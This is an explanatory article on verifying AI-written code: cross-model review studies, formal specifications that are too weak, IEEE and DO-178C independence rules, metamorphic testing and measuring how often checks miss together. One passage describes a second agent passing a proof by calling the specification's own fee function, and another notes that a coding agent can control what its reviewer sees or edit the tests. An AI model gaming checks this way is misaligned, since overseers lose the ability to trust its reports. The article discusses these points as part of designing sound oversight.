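This is the crossed design that the studies of AI-written tests lacked, so the same calculation applies. Claude corrected 79% of GPT-5.5's faulty programs and 30% of its own, a gap of 49 points. GPT-5.5 corrected 64% of its own and 30% of Claude's, a gap of 34 points in the other direction. On average, the models' correction rate was about 8 points lower for their own code than for the other model's. But Claude had written only ten faulty programs, so the true difference could easily be zero or more than 20 points. Some corrections were trivial, such as removing formatting marks that stopped the program from running.

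The clearer result is that GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's correct programs, often by replacing a working approach with its own, and the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. A different reviewer is therefore no improvement if it is weaker than the author and can rewrite the code. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the reviewer first decide whether the program needs changing.

A developer can also use two reviewers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 short works that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, ten of them programs and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two Claude reviews in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors between them, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85. On the 145 errors for which all the reviews ran successfully, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so some of the gain may come from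 GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

Even the mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, did not find errors independently. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, compared with about 24 expected by chance. This is weak evidence, because Claude planted the errors, according to Song's logs, and the records of Claude's reviews lack the original output.

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't help when neither model has learned the rule being broken. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted violations of industry rules in five functions and had four AI tools each review every function five times. One function accepted a medical code for an external cause, such as a fall, as a patient's principal diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. No tool flagged this in any review. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft.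 Gemini found the mistake every time, and the other three tools never did. All five of Claude's reviews described the swapped values as the official ones.

Zietsman removed code comments that stated the rules in an earlier version of the experiment, because with them the reviewer only had to compare the code with its comments. The bugs were few and deliberately obscure, so the catch rates don't apply to ordinary code. The results do show that a confident reviewer may be repeating the mistaken assumption that caused the bug.

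### How many real faults do AI reviewers find?

AI reviewers find bugs that people miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects and had models review the changes that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 listed 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the missed ones among its five most serious findings. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Results were up to 25.5 percentage points lower on private company code, where the reviewer more often needed to know about the rest of the project.

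The study does not count false alarms, and people probably wrote most of the changes, which date back to 2015. Its catch rates therefore don't measure how often AI reviewers miss faults in AI-written code. *Broken by Default* (2026) comes closer because it tested models on 89 of their own programs, in each of which an automated solver had proved a security weakness. When asked to look for weaknesses, the models identified 70 of them (79%). They could evidently recognize weaknesses that they had failed to avoid when writing the code. But every program in this test was faulty, so a model that always reported a weakness would have scored 100%.

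A reviewer usually sees code that has already passed its tests, and the faults left in such code are harder to find. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested reviewers on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three levels of effort, and could run code and write their own tests.

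The best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. At low effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, accepted between 51% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected up to 20% of the correct ones. If one patch in six is wrong before review, acceptance by the best setting lowers the probability that a patch is wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%.

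Some of these misses may have been correct verdicts. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Those tests were derived from the project's official fix, which is not always the only reasonable one. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose product includes an AI review step, but it is hard to see how that would have influenced them, given the unflattering result.

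Remembering the official fix did not seem to help. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that relied on a memory of the fix, compared with 46% in its other reviews. Harder patches may explain part of this difference. Also, Opus 5.5, the model under test, judged which reviews relied on memory.

Disputed standards of correctness also affect the count of false alarms. *Pramana* (2026) used panels of three AI reviewers, which caught more than 96% of the faulty programs in two public collections. On one collection, the panels also rejected 42% to 67% of the programs labelled correct, but some of the rejected programs had real faults that the collection's tests had missed. A panel of three Claude models had the fewest false alarms. The panel of models from three companies did worse, probably because its members were weaker.

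A person can filter out some of an AI reviewer's false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. People working with a model reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone.

An AI reviewer can miss people's concerns about what the software should do. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI reviews with concerns people had raised about instruction files for coding agents. The tools found 5% to 7% of the concerns they could check against facts, and at most 2.2% of those about whether an instruction should exist.

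### What a formal proof checks

In *formal verification*, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every input that the specification covers. The specification must be in formal logic. It usually has a *precondition*, which states what the program may assume about its input, and a *postcondition*, which states what must be true of the output. Several steps connect what the shop's owner wants to a verified program:

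| Step | Delivery-fee example | What can reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Free delivery from €50 | Only the owner |
| Formal specification | The fee is 0 if total ≥ 50, otherwise 5 | People, examples, tests of the specification |
| Code | `if total >= 50: return 0` | The proof fails |
| Proof | Steps from the code to the specification | The checker rejects a wrong step |
| Proof checker | A program that applies fixed rules of logic | Its developers and users, or a second checker |

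A sound checker rejects every wrong proof, so it makes no difference who writes the proof. In systems such as Lean, a small core program checks every step. Dafny, a language that many of the studies below use, instead turns the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver. This means trusting much more software than in Lean, but people wrote that software long before the program being checked, and its faults are unrelated to how a model interprets "€50 or more".

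If the checker is sound, then within the limits of what it models,

P(undetected fault) = P(the program does something unintended that the specification allows)

With a formal proof, a wrong program can get through only if the specification is wrong too. The proof is a much stronger check than a review, provided that the specification is right. But if a model misreads the owner's sentence and writes both the program and the specification from that misreading, the proof will confirm that the two match even though both are wrong.

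### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that it works. The model writes this in Dafny, where `ensures` introduces a postcondition:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no number in the output `b` be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof succeeds.

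Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out this program but not one that returns only zeros. Requiring the same values rules out the zeros, but a program could still repeat one value and drop another. For the input [3, 1, 3], the possibilities are:

| Output | In order? | Same length? | Same set of values? | Each value equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no | no |
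| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The missing condition is that every value must occur as often in the output as in the input, which also settles the length:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With both conditions, each input has only one possible output. The specification is then complete, but it is still wrong if the user wanted the largest number first.

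A precondition can also make a proof worthless. If the delivery-fee specification has a precondition that excludes totals of exactly €50, the faulty function satisfies the specification, but the proof doesn't cover the only total the function gets wrong.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model-written specification whose postcondition was too weak and whose precondition was too strict. The specification was for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into "A" would satisfy it. The precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verification tool accepted this specification without errors, and it also accepted one whose only postcondition was "true", which every program satisfies.

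### How often are machine-written specifications too weak?

Researchers can test a specification by deliberately breaking a verified program and running the proof again. If a sorting program that drops the last item still passes, the specification is too weak. *MutDafny* (2025) did this with 118,458 small changes, called *mutants*, to 794 Dafny programs. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants. A surviving mutant does not always reveal a weak specification, because some changes don't affect what the program does. The researchers examined 24 files and found five weak specifications, four of them in programs that language models had generated.

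The collection also contains specifications written by people, so the 82% figure does not describe model-written specifications alone. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) tested model-written postconditions, and Claude 4.5 achieved a completeness score of only 0.21. The score depends on which mutants are used. Claude's rose to 0.29 when the researchers left out mutants written by language models, and another model's score also rose when they left out mutants made by fixed rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Each kind exposes weaknesses that the other misses, so a specification that catches every mutant of one kind may still be too weak.

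Another way to test a specification is to give it an input with a wrong output and check whether it rejects the pair. A good sorting specification must reject the output [] for the input [3, 1]. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) collects such pairs by running damaged versions of a correct program. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model generate plausible wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one. It then trains models to write better specifications, using the share of these outputs that a specification rejects as a reward.

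These methods find specifications that allow too much, but they need a source of right answers. *SpecRL* takes them from the program and treats any other output as wrong, which is reasonable if the program is known to be correct. Applied to the shop's faulty function, it would penalize a specification for allowing a fee of €0 on a €50 order. The owner's real rule would therefore lose marks, while the misread specification would get a perfect score.

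Ambiguity causes a similar problem. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats reference outputs as the right answers, but acknowledges that an ambiguous description may allow other readings. It also notes that a rejected mutant proves only that the specification excludes at least one wrong output.

One agent can write the specification and another the program, and a verifier can then check that they match. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) found that this arrangement needs its own safeguards. If the specification defines the right fee with a function called `CorrectFee`, the second agent can write a program that just calls that function. The proof then succeeds, and the program is right if the specification is, but only the first agent has interpreted the owner's sentence. The study removes such cases from its count of agreements and tests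 the remaining specifications with mutants. Two agents that misread the sentence in the same way would still pass both checks.

A person who knows what the program is meant to do can catch errors that these methods can't. The specification can be much shorter than the code. For sorting, the complete specification has only two conditions, which are much quicker to read than a fast sorting program. Mutants also help readers who find logic difficult, because each surviving mutant gives them a concrete case to judge. An owner who might not notice a wrong symbol in a formula can still say whether a €50 order should be charged €5.

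### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the properties in its specification. A program proved to sort correctly may still take hours on a long list, unless somebody has also specified and proved a limit on its running time. A function that compares passwords may be correct but take slightly longer when more of the first characters match, which lets an attacker guess the password one character at a time.

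Proofs also depend on a simplified model of the machine, in which the processor carries out each instruction as documented and memory keeps what the program stored. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but those in many other languages do. A proof that treats integers as unlimited doesn't cover what happens when a sum exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value that a common 32-bit format can hold. The compiler can also introduce faults, unless someone has verified it.

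An AI model's misunderstanding is most likely to return through assumptions about libraries and outside services. Developers rarely prove that every library they use is correct. Instead, they write down what a library function is supposed to do, and the verifier assumes that it does so. Suppose a model writes discount code as if Python's `round` function always rounded a half upwards, and records that behaviour as an assumption for the proof. The proof succeeds, but `round(2.5)` is 2, because Python rounds a half to the nearest even number. A test that runs the real function on 2.5 would expose the mistake if its expected value came from the shop's price list.

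## What would independent verification take?

Engineers had rules about who may check critical software long before AI models wrote code. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a software verification standard from a professional body for engineers, defines three kinds of independence (IEEE, 2005). IEEE has since revised the standard (IEEE, 2025). *Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in developing the software and work out for themselves what problem it should solve. *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. *Financial independence* means that the developers don't control the budget for checking.

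All three have equivalents when the author and the checker are AI models. To be technically independent, the checking model needs to start from the original requirement. If it starts from the author's code, plan or summary, it has not worked out the problem for itself, even if the two models come from different companies. IEEE also asks checkers to use their own tools, or to test any tools they share with the developers, unless those tools have a long history of use. A developer could therefore rely on an established compiler without testing it, but not on a comparison script the coding agent had just written.

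Managerial independence is easy to lose in an agent's workflow, because the coding agent often decides which files the reviewer sees, when the review happens and how much of the result to pass on to the user. Managerial independence requires that the reviewer can open any file, that its objections reach a person without the coding agent's approval, and that the coding agent cannot edit the tests.

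The budget for verification is mostly computing time. An agent with a fixed allowance may use nearly all of it on the program, so the developer should reserve a share for checking. The size of that share matters. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 accepted far fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort.

IEEE describes five arrangements with different degrees of independence. In the "classical" arrangement, a separate organisation with its own management and budget does the checking. Regulators generally require this where an error could kill people. In the "internal" arrangement, the developer's own company does the checking, which IEEE considers vulnerable to the same assumptions that led the developers to miss the error. If a company uses the same model to write and review code, its arrangement is at best internal. If the coding agent calls the reviewer as a step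 in its own work, the arrangement is closer to what IEEE calls "embedded", which has minimal independence of every kind.

DO-178C, the guidance for software in aircraft, requires more independence where failures are more dangerous. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives these counts:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
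| B | hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | major | 62 | 8 |
| D | minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | none on safety | 0 | 0 |

Independence here means that the people who verify an item did not develop it. Even at level A, its developers may verify more than half of the objectives.

This definition doesn't fit models well. Two sessions of one model have no memory of each other, but in Eckhardt and Lee's terms they are two draws from a single population. A company could also have one engineer ask a model for the code and another ask the same model for the tests. Two people would be responsible, but the model could make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

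Rules of this kind specify who should check the work and assume that the errors will then differ. IEEE's standard states this assumption in its advice on comparing old software with a newly built prototype. It warns that an error in the prototype can mask a similar one in the software, but adds that the likelihood of two independent sources making similar errors "should be small or unlikely". Knight and Leveson's experiment, published 18 years earlier, had found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent.

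Separate checkers have still proved useful. NASA reports that new tools and perspectives revealed problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, although its best engineers had worked on both. But these discoveries can't show how many errors the developers and the separate checkers both missed.

### Which separations remove which errors?

A developer can separate a model from its checker in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

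| What differs | Shared error that this removes | Shared error that can remain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new session without the code | Expected values copied from the code | The model's habits, the wording | Several experiments |
| The prompt | Very little | Nearly everything | Measured, almost no benefit |
| The programming language | Faults tied to a language or its libraries | Misreadings, wrong methods | Measured, small benefit |
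| The model | Habits of one model | Habits from similar training | Measured, larger but partial benefit |
| The model's developer | Habits from one company's training | Habits from common public data | Some evidence, mostly not about code |
| The reading of the requirements | One reader's misinterpretation | A wrong requirement | Older experiments with people |
| The method of checking | Blind spots of one method | A wrong requirement | One small experiment with people |
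| A person or measurement outside the system | A wrong requirement | That source's own errors | Mostly argument |

The rows are ordered by what the author and checker still have in common, not by the size of the measured benefit. A new session without the code leaves two of the three causes of shared error in place, yet it has some of the best evidence. Konstantinou and colleagues found that it raised detection of hard faults from 14% to 25%. Making one separation also doesn't provide the others. For example, a tester from another company who reads the faulty code first loses the benefit of the first row.

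The best comparison of prompts, languages and models comes from Nogueira and colleagues. Mixing models improved voting the most, mixing languages helped much less, and mixing prompts helped very little. All three effects were statistically significant, though the effect of mixing prompts was only barely so (p = 0.043).

The same study shows why a developer shouldn't judge programs' independence by how different their code looks. The Python programs had the least similar text, averaging 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for Java, C and C++. But they had the most similar failures of any language, with an overlap score of 2.34. They probably relied on the same libraries, as the researchers suggest. Pairing a Python program with a Java program lowered the score to 1.88, which is still far from independence.

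The effects of changing the model and changing its developer are hard to separate in these results because several of the twelve models came from the same companies. Most of the evidence that the developer matters comes from multiple-choice questions.

A separate reading of the requirements matters because ordinary testing often misses mistakes in reading them. Bishop describes a German experiment with reactor-protection programs in which 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only two of the 12 from the specification. Specification faults made up 12% of all faults before testing and 56% of those that remained afterward.

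Different readers can expose such faults. When teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor-protection programs, comparing the three programs revealed seven faults, all due to gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Five appeared in only one program and two appeared in two, so for each fault at least one team had read the requirements correctly. Three sessions of one model may well agree more often than three teams in different countries. Writing a second specification is a less certain remedy because, as Bishop warns, the two specifications may not be equivalent, and then two correct programs can disagree.

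If the owner wrote down the wrong rule, no reader of the requirements can help. Bishop suggests that diversity may be more useful in the wider system than in the software in such cases. In CANDU nuclear reactors, for example, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so neither depends on the other's output. A shop has simpler options, such as comparing the fees its new function calculates with last year's receipts, or looking into customers' complaints.

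### Asking a different question

A developer can also keep the same checker and use *property-based testing*. The checker states a rule that every output must satisfy, instead of an expected value, and a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule.

Suppose a model writes a function to split a restaurant bill equally among three people but doesn't account for the leftover cent. A bill of €10.00 becomes three shares of €3.33, and the model's test passes because it checks for exactly those shares. The rule "the shares add up to the bill" can be tested without working out the correct shares. The function breaks this rule for two thirds of all possible bills, including €10.00, so a few random inputs will expose the fault. The model can easily state the rule even if it got the division wrong, because the rule follows from what it means to split a bill.

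A rule can also be too weak, like the incomplete specification of a sorting program. If the rule for splitting a bill is only that the shares add up to the total, a function that charges the whole bill to one person satisfies it.

*Metamorphic testing* checks a relation between the outputs of two or more runs. The launch interceptor programs written by coding agents are a good example to try it on, because 18 of the 48 shared the same fault. When checking whether three points fit inside a given circle, those 18 programs used the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them.

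A tester who doesn't know how to calculate either circle can still reason as follows. If three points fit inside a circle, they must still fit after one of them moves to somewhere inside the triangle that they form, because the circle contains the whole triangle. For a circle of radius 5, take the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 4), and then move the last point to (4, 1):

| Last point | Radius of the smallest enclosing circle | Radius of the circle through all three points | Correct output | Faulty output |
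|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | fit | fit |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 8.5 | fit | don't fit |

The faulty program's two outputs contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. Comparing most of these 18 programs with one another would not reveal the fault, but checking this relation reveals it with two runs of a single program.

The choice of relation matters. Take the averaging kernel that ignores the last 104 of 1,000 columns, and give it a row that contains 1,000 in the last column and 0 everywhere else:

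| Change to the row | Average should | Kernel's output before | Kernel's output after | Fault revealed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every value | rise by 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Double every value | double | 0 | 0 | no |
| Reverse the columns | stay the same | 0 | 1.12 | yes |

Only the last relation moves a value from a column that the kernel ignores to one that it uses.

Neither technique catches every shared misreading. The faulty delivery-fee function satisfies the rules that a larger order never has a higher delivery fee and that splitting an order in two never saves money on delivery. Charging for delivery on orders up to and including €50 is consistent but isn't what the owner wanted, and a relation that holds for both this reading and the owner's can't distinguish them. Neither Konstantinou and colleagues nor Ron and colleagues tried such relations on their models' programs, so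 the claim that they would catch many of the faults that models share still rests on argument.

In 1987, Paul Ammann and Knight proposed *data diversity*, a related way to keep a faulty program working. Programs often fail only in special cases, so a slightly different version of the same input may avoid the failure. If a check rejects the first output, the system expresses the input differently and runs the same program again. For example, it might rotate the coordinates if only the relative positions of the points matter.

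They tried this on seven known faults in the launch interceptor programs by students. Since radar measurements are never exact, they moved every point a small, fixed distance in a random direction. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and the distances were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. For four of the faults, a single retry at the smallest distance eliminated practically every failure. The other three were more stubborn:

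| Fault | Distance moved | Failures left after one retry | Failures left after three retries | Expected after three if retries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 0.01 | 59% | 29% | 21% |
| 7.1 | 0.1 | 26% | 3% | 2% |
| 9.1 | 0.01 | 90% | 74% | 73% |
| 9.1 | 0.1 | 39% | 7% | 6% |
| 6.2 | 0.01 | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| 6.2 | 0.1 | 87% | 75% | 66% |

The last column is the cube of the single-retry figure. The actual figures are mostly higher because some inputs lie deep inside the region where the program fails, and a retry that starts there is likely to fail again. For each input that fails, let Q be the probability that a slightly altered version also fails. After n retries, the share of failures left is E[Qⁿ], which is larger than E[Q]ⁿ whenever Q varies between inputs. Differences in difficulty between inputs have the same effect on separately written programs.

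These figures assume a check that recognises every wrong output. Without one, a tester can compare the outputs for the original and altered inputs and investigate any difference, but near a boundary the correct output may change too. For example, changing the total of a €50 order to €49.99 changes the correct fee, while describing the order as two items of €25 leaves both the total and the failure unchanged.

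### Measuring how often checks miss together

The separations and methods above are reasons to expect independence, but a developer can also measure it. To collect faults typical of the author model, the developer has it write programs for tasks with trusted answers and keeps the faulty ones. The developer then runs every check on each faulty program. A check should count as successful only if it also accepts a correct program for the same task, since one that rejects everything would otherwise score 100%.

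As an invented example, suppose that a developer has 400 faulty programs and two checks:

| | Review catches fault | Review misses fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch fault | 260 | 20 | 280 |
| Tests miss fault | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The tests miss 30% of the faults and the review misses 20%. If the misses were independent, both would miss 6%, or 24 faults. In fact both miss 60, or 15%. Bishop describes a *dependency factor* that expresses this comparison for pairs of programs, and it works for pairs of checks too:

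D = P(both miss) / (P(tests miss) × P(review misses))

Here D is 0.15/0.06 = 2.5. A value of 1 would mean that the checks are independent, and a value below 1 would mean that they complement each other. The review's miss rate on faults that have already passed the tests is more useful for deciding whether to add the review. That rate is 60/120, or 50%, so the review halves the number of undetected faults. Its overall miss rate of 20% would suggest that it removes four fifths of them.

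A single dependency factor can hide the cause. A developer can look for it by sorting faults into classes. Suppose that 300 of the 400 faults are slips and 100 are misreadings of the specification:

| Class | Faults | Tests miss | Review misses | Both miss if independent within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 300 | 10% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Misreadings | 100 | 90% | 65% | 58.5 |

These add up to the 60 joint misses in the example, so the two checks are independent within each class. They are dependent overall only because both have trouble catching misreadings. Adding another check that is good at finding slips would hardly help.

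Ignoring dependence can also make a developer badly underestimate how many faults are left. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Testers can estimate the total number of faults in the same way, by multiplying the numbers that the two checks find and dividing by the number that both find. In the example, this gives 280 × 320 / 260, or about 345 faults. The checks have found 340 in total, so the estimate implies that about five remain, but the actual number is 60.

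A developer needs a large sample to claim a low miss rate. If a check misses 1% of faults, the probability that it misses none of n independently chosen faults is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So a developer who finds no misses among about 300 faults can claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The same claim requires 473 faults if there is one miss and 628 if there are two.

A check must miss considerably fewer than 1% of faults to have a good chance of passing this test. One that misses 0.5% would catch all 299 only 22% of the time. If two checks each miss 10% of faults, multiplying the rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but a developer who wants to show that both checks miss the same fault less than 1% of the time still needs to test them on about 300 faults without a joint miss.

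The faults must also be varied. On one of the problems Nogueira and colleagues examined, 254 programs had the same fault, and catching it in all of them is little evidence that a check would catch other faults. Faults become harder to collect as models improve. If one program in 100 is faulty, collecting 300 faulty programs requires about 30,000 programs and a trusted way to recognise the faulty ones.

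Planting faults takes much less work, but planted faults may differ from real ones. Software that plants faults usually makes small changes, such as replacing one symbol, while a model's fault may affect the whole design. Even faults that look the same may occur in different places. A tool might replace `>=` with `>` anywhere in a program, including many places where the requirement is clear and a checker will easily catch the change. A model is more likely to make that mistake where the wording is easy to misread, and a similar checker may misread it too. Planted faults can therefore give a good estimate of how often a check misses faults in general, but not of the covariance between the author's errors and the checker's.

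A sample of collected faults is also biased, because it includes only faults that the trusted tests revealed. If the people who wrote those tests made the same mistake as the model, the sample will not include that fault, and the measured miss rate will be too low.

### What does independence cost?

A person who knows what the software is for can provide the most independent check, but people are slow, and a coding agent can rewrite a program many times while it waits for them. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the US Air Force found that separate checkers caught errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that checkers further from the developers' daily work took longer to deliver their findings.

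People also write wrong tests. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real programming problems that human reviewers screened for unfair tests and other defects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole collection, even if every other test is sound. The 59.4% doesn't apply to human-written tests in general, because flawed tests are one reason models fail and are therefore more common in this sample.

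Mistakes in acceptance tests can also hide faults for a long time. In the reactor project with teams from three countries, the final programs were supposed to be perfect, but Bishop reports that a later comparison with other versions revealed that they shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

Wrong tests also distort the measurement of independence. Suppose 20 of the 400 programs in the earlier example are correct, but a wrong test labelled them faulty. If both checks accept them, they count as 20 joint misses. Removing them lowers the joint miss rate from 15% to 10.5%.

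Independent checks take a lot of work and are imperfect, so there is a good case for also using easier checks whose errors partly overlap with the author's. These catch many mistakes before a person has to read the code. Bishop describes an experiment in which automated comparison of the launch interceptor programs found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods did. In a repetition of the reactor project, comparison found 31 of 33. He suggests that procedure explains part of the difference. The reactor team investigated every disagreement and tested again after each repair, while the launch interceptor study counted a fault as found only if the majority was right. A developer who runs several easy checks should likewise investigate every failed check, even if most pass.

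The case against cheap checks is that developers may trust them too much. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and that a person who reviews them all catches 60 of the faults. An AI check catches 40 of the 100, including eight that the person would miss:

| Who checks | Faulty programs left |
|---|---|
| Person only | 40 |
| AI check and person | 32 |
| AI check only | 60 |

The AI check is worth having if the person still reviews everything that passes. If the person relies on it and stops reviewing, 50% more faults get through than before the company introduced it. In this example, as many faults get through as before if the person skips about 29% of the programs that pass, chosen at random.

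A company that can't afford to have people review everything can still choose where to use them, as aviation does with its levels. A program that calculates insulin doses should have every requirement independently checked, while one that resizes holiday photographs may not need any independent checks. Within a program, people can concentrate on the faults that cheap checks are likely to miss. In the earlier example with 400 faults, nearly all of the 60 that got past both the tests and the review were misreadings. Asking the shop's owner what a customer should pay on a €50 order is a faster way to find those than reading the code line by line.

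Models can help find such questions. If two of them read a requirement differently, the developer can look for an order on which their programs disagree and ask the owner about it. But if both models make the same mistake, their programs won't disagree, so the developer should also ask about every boundary the requirement mentions.
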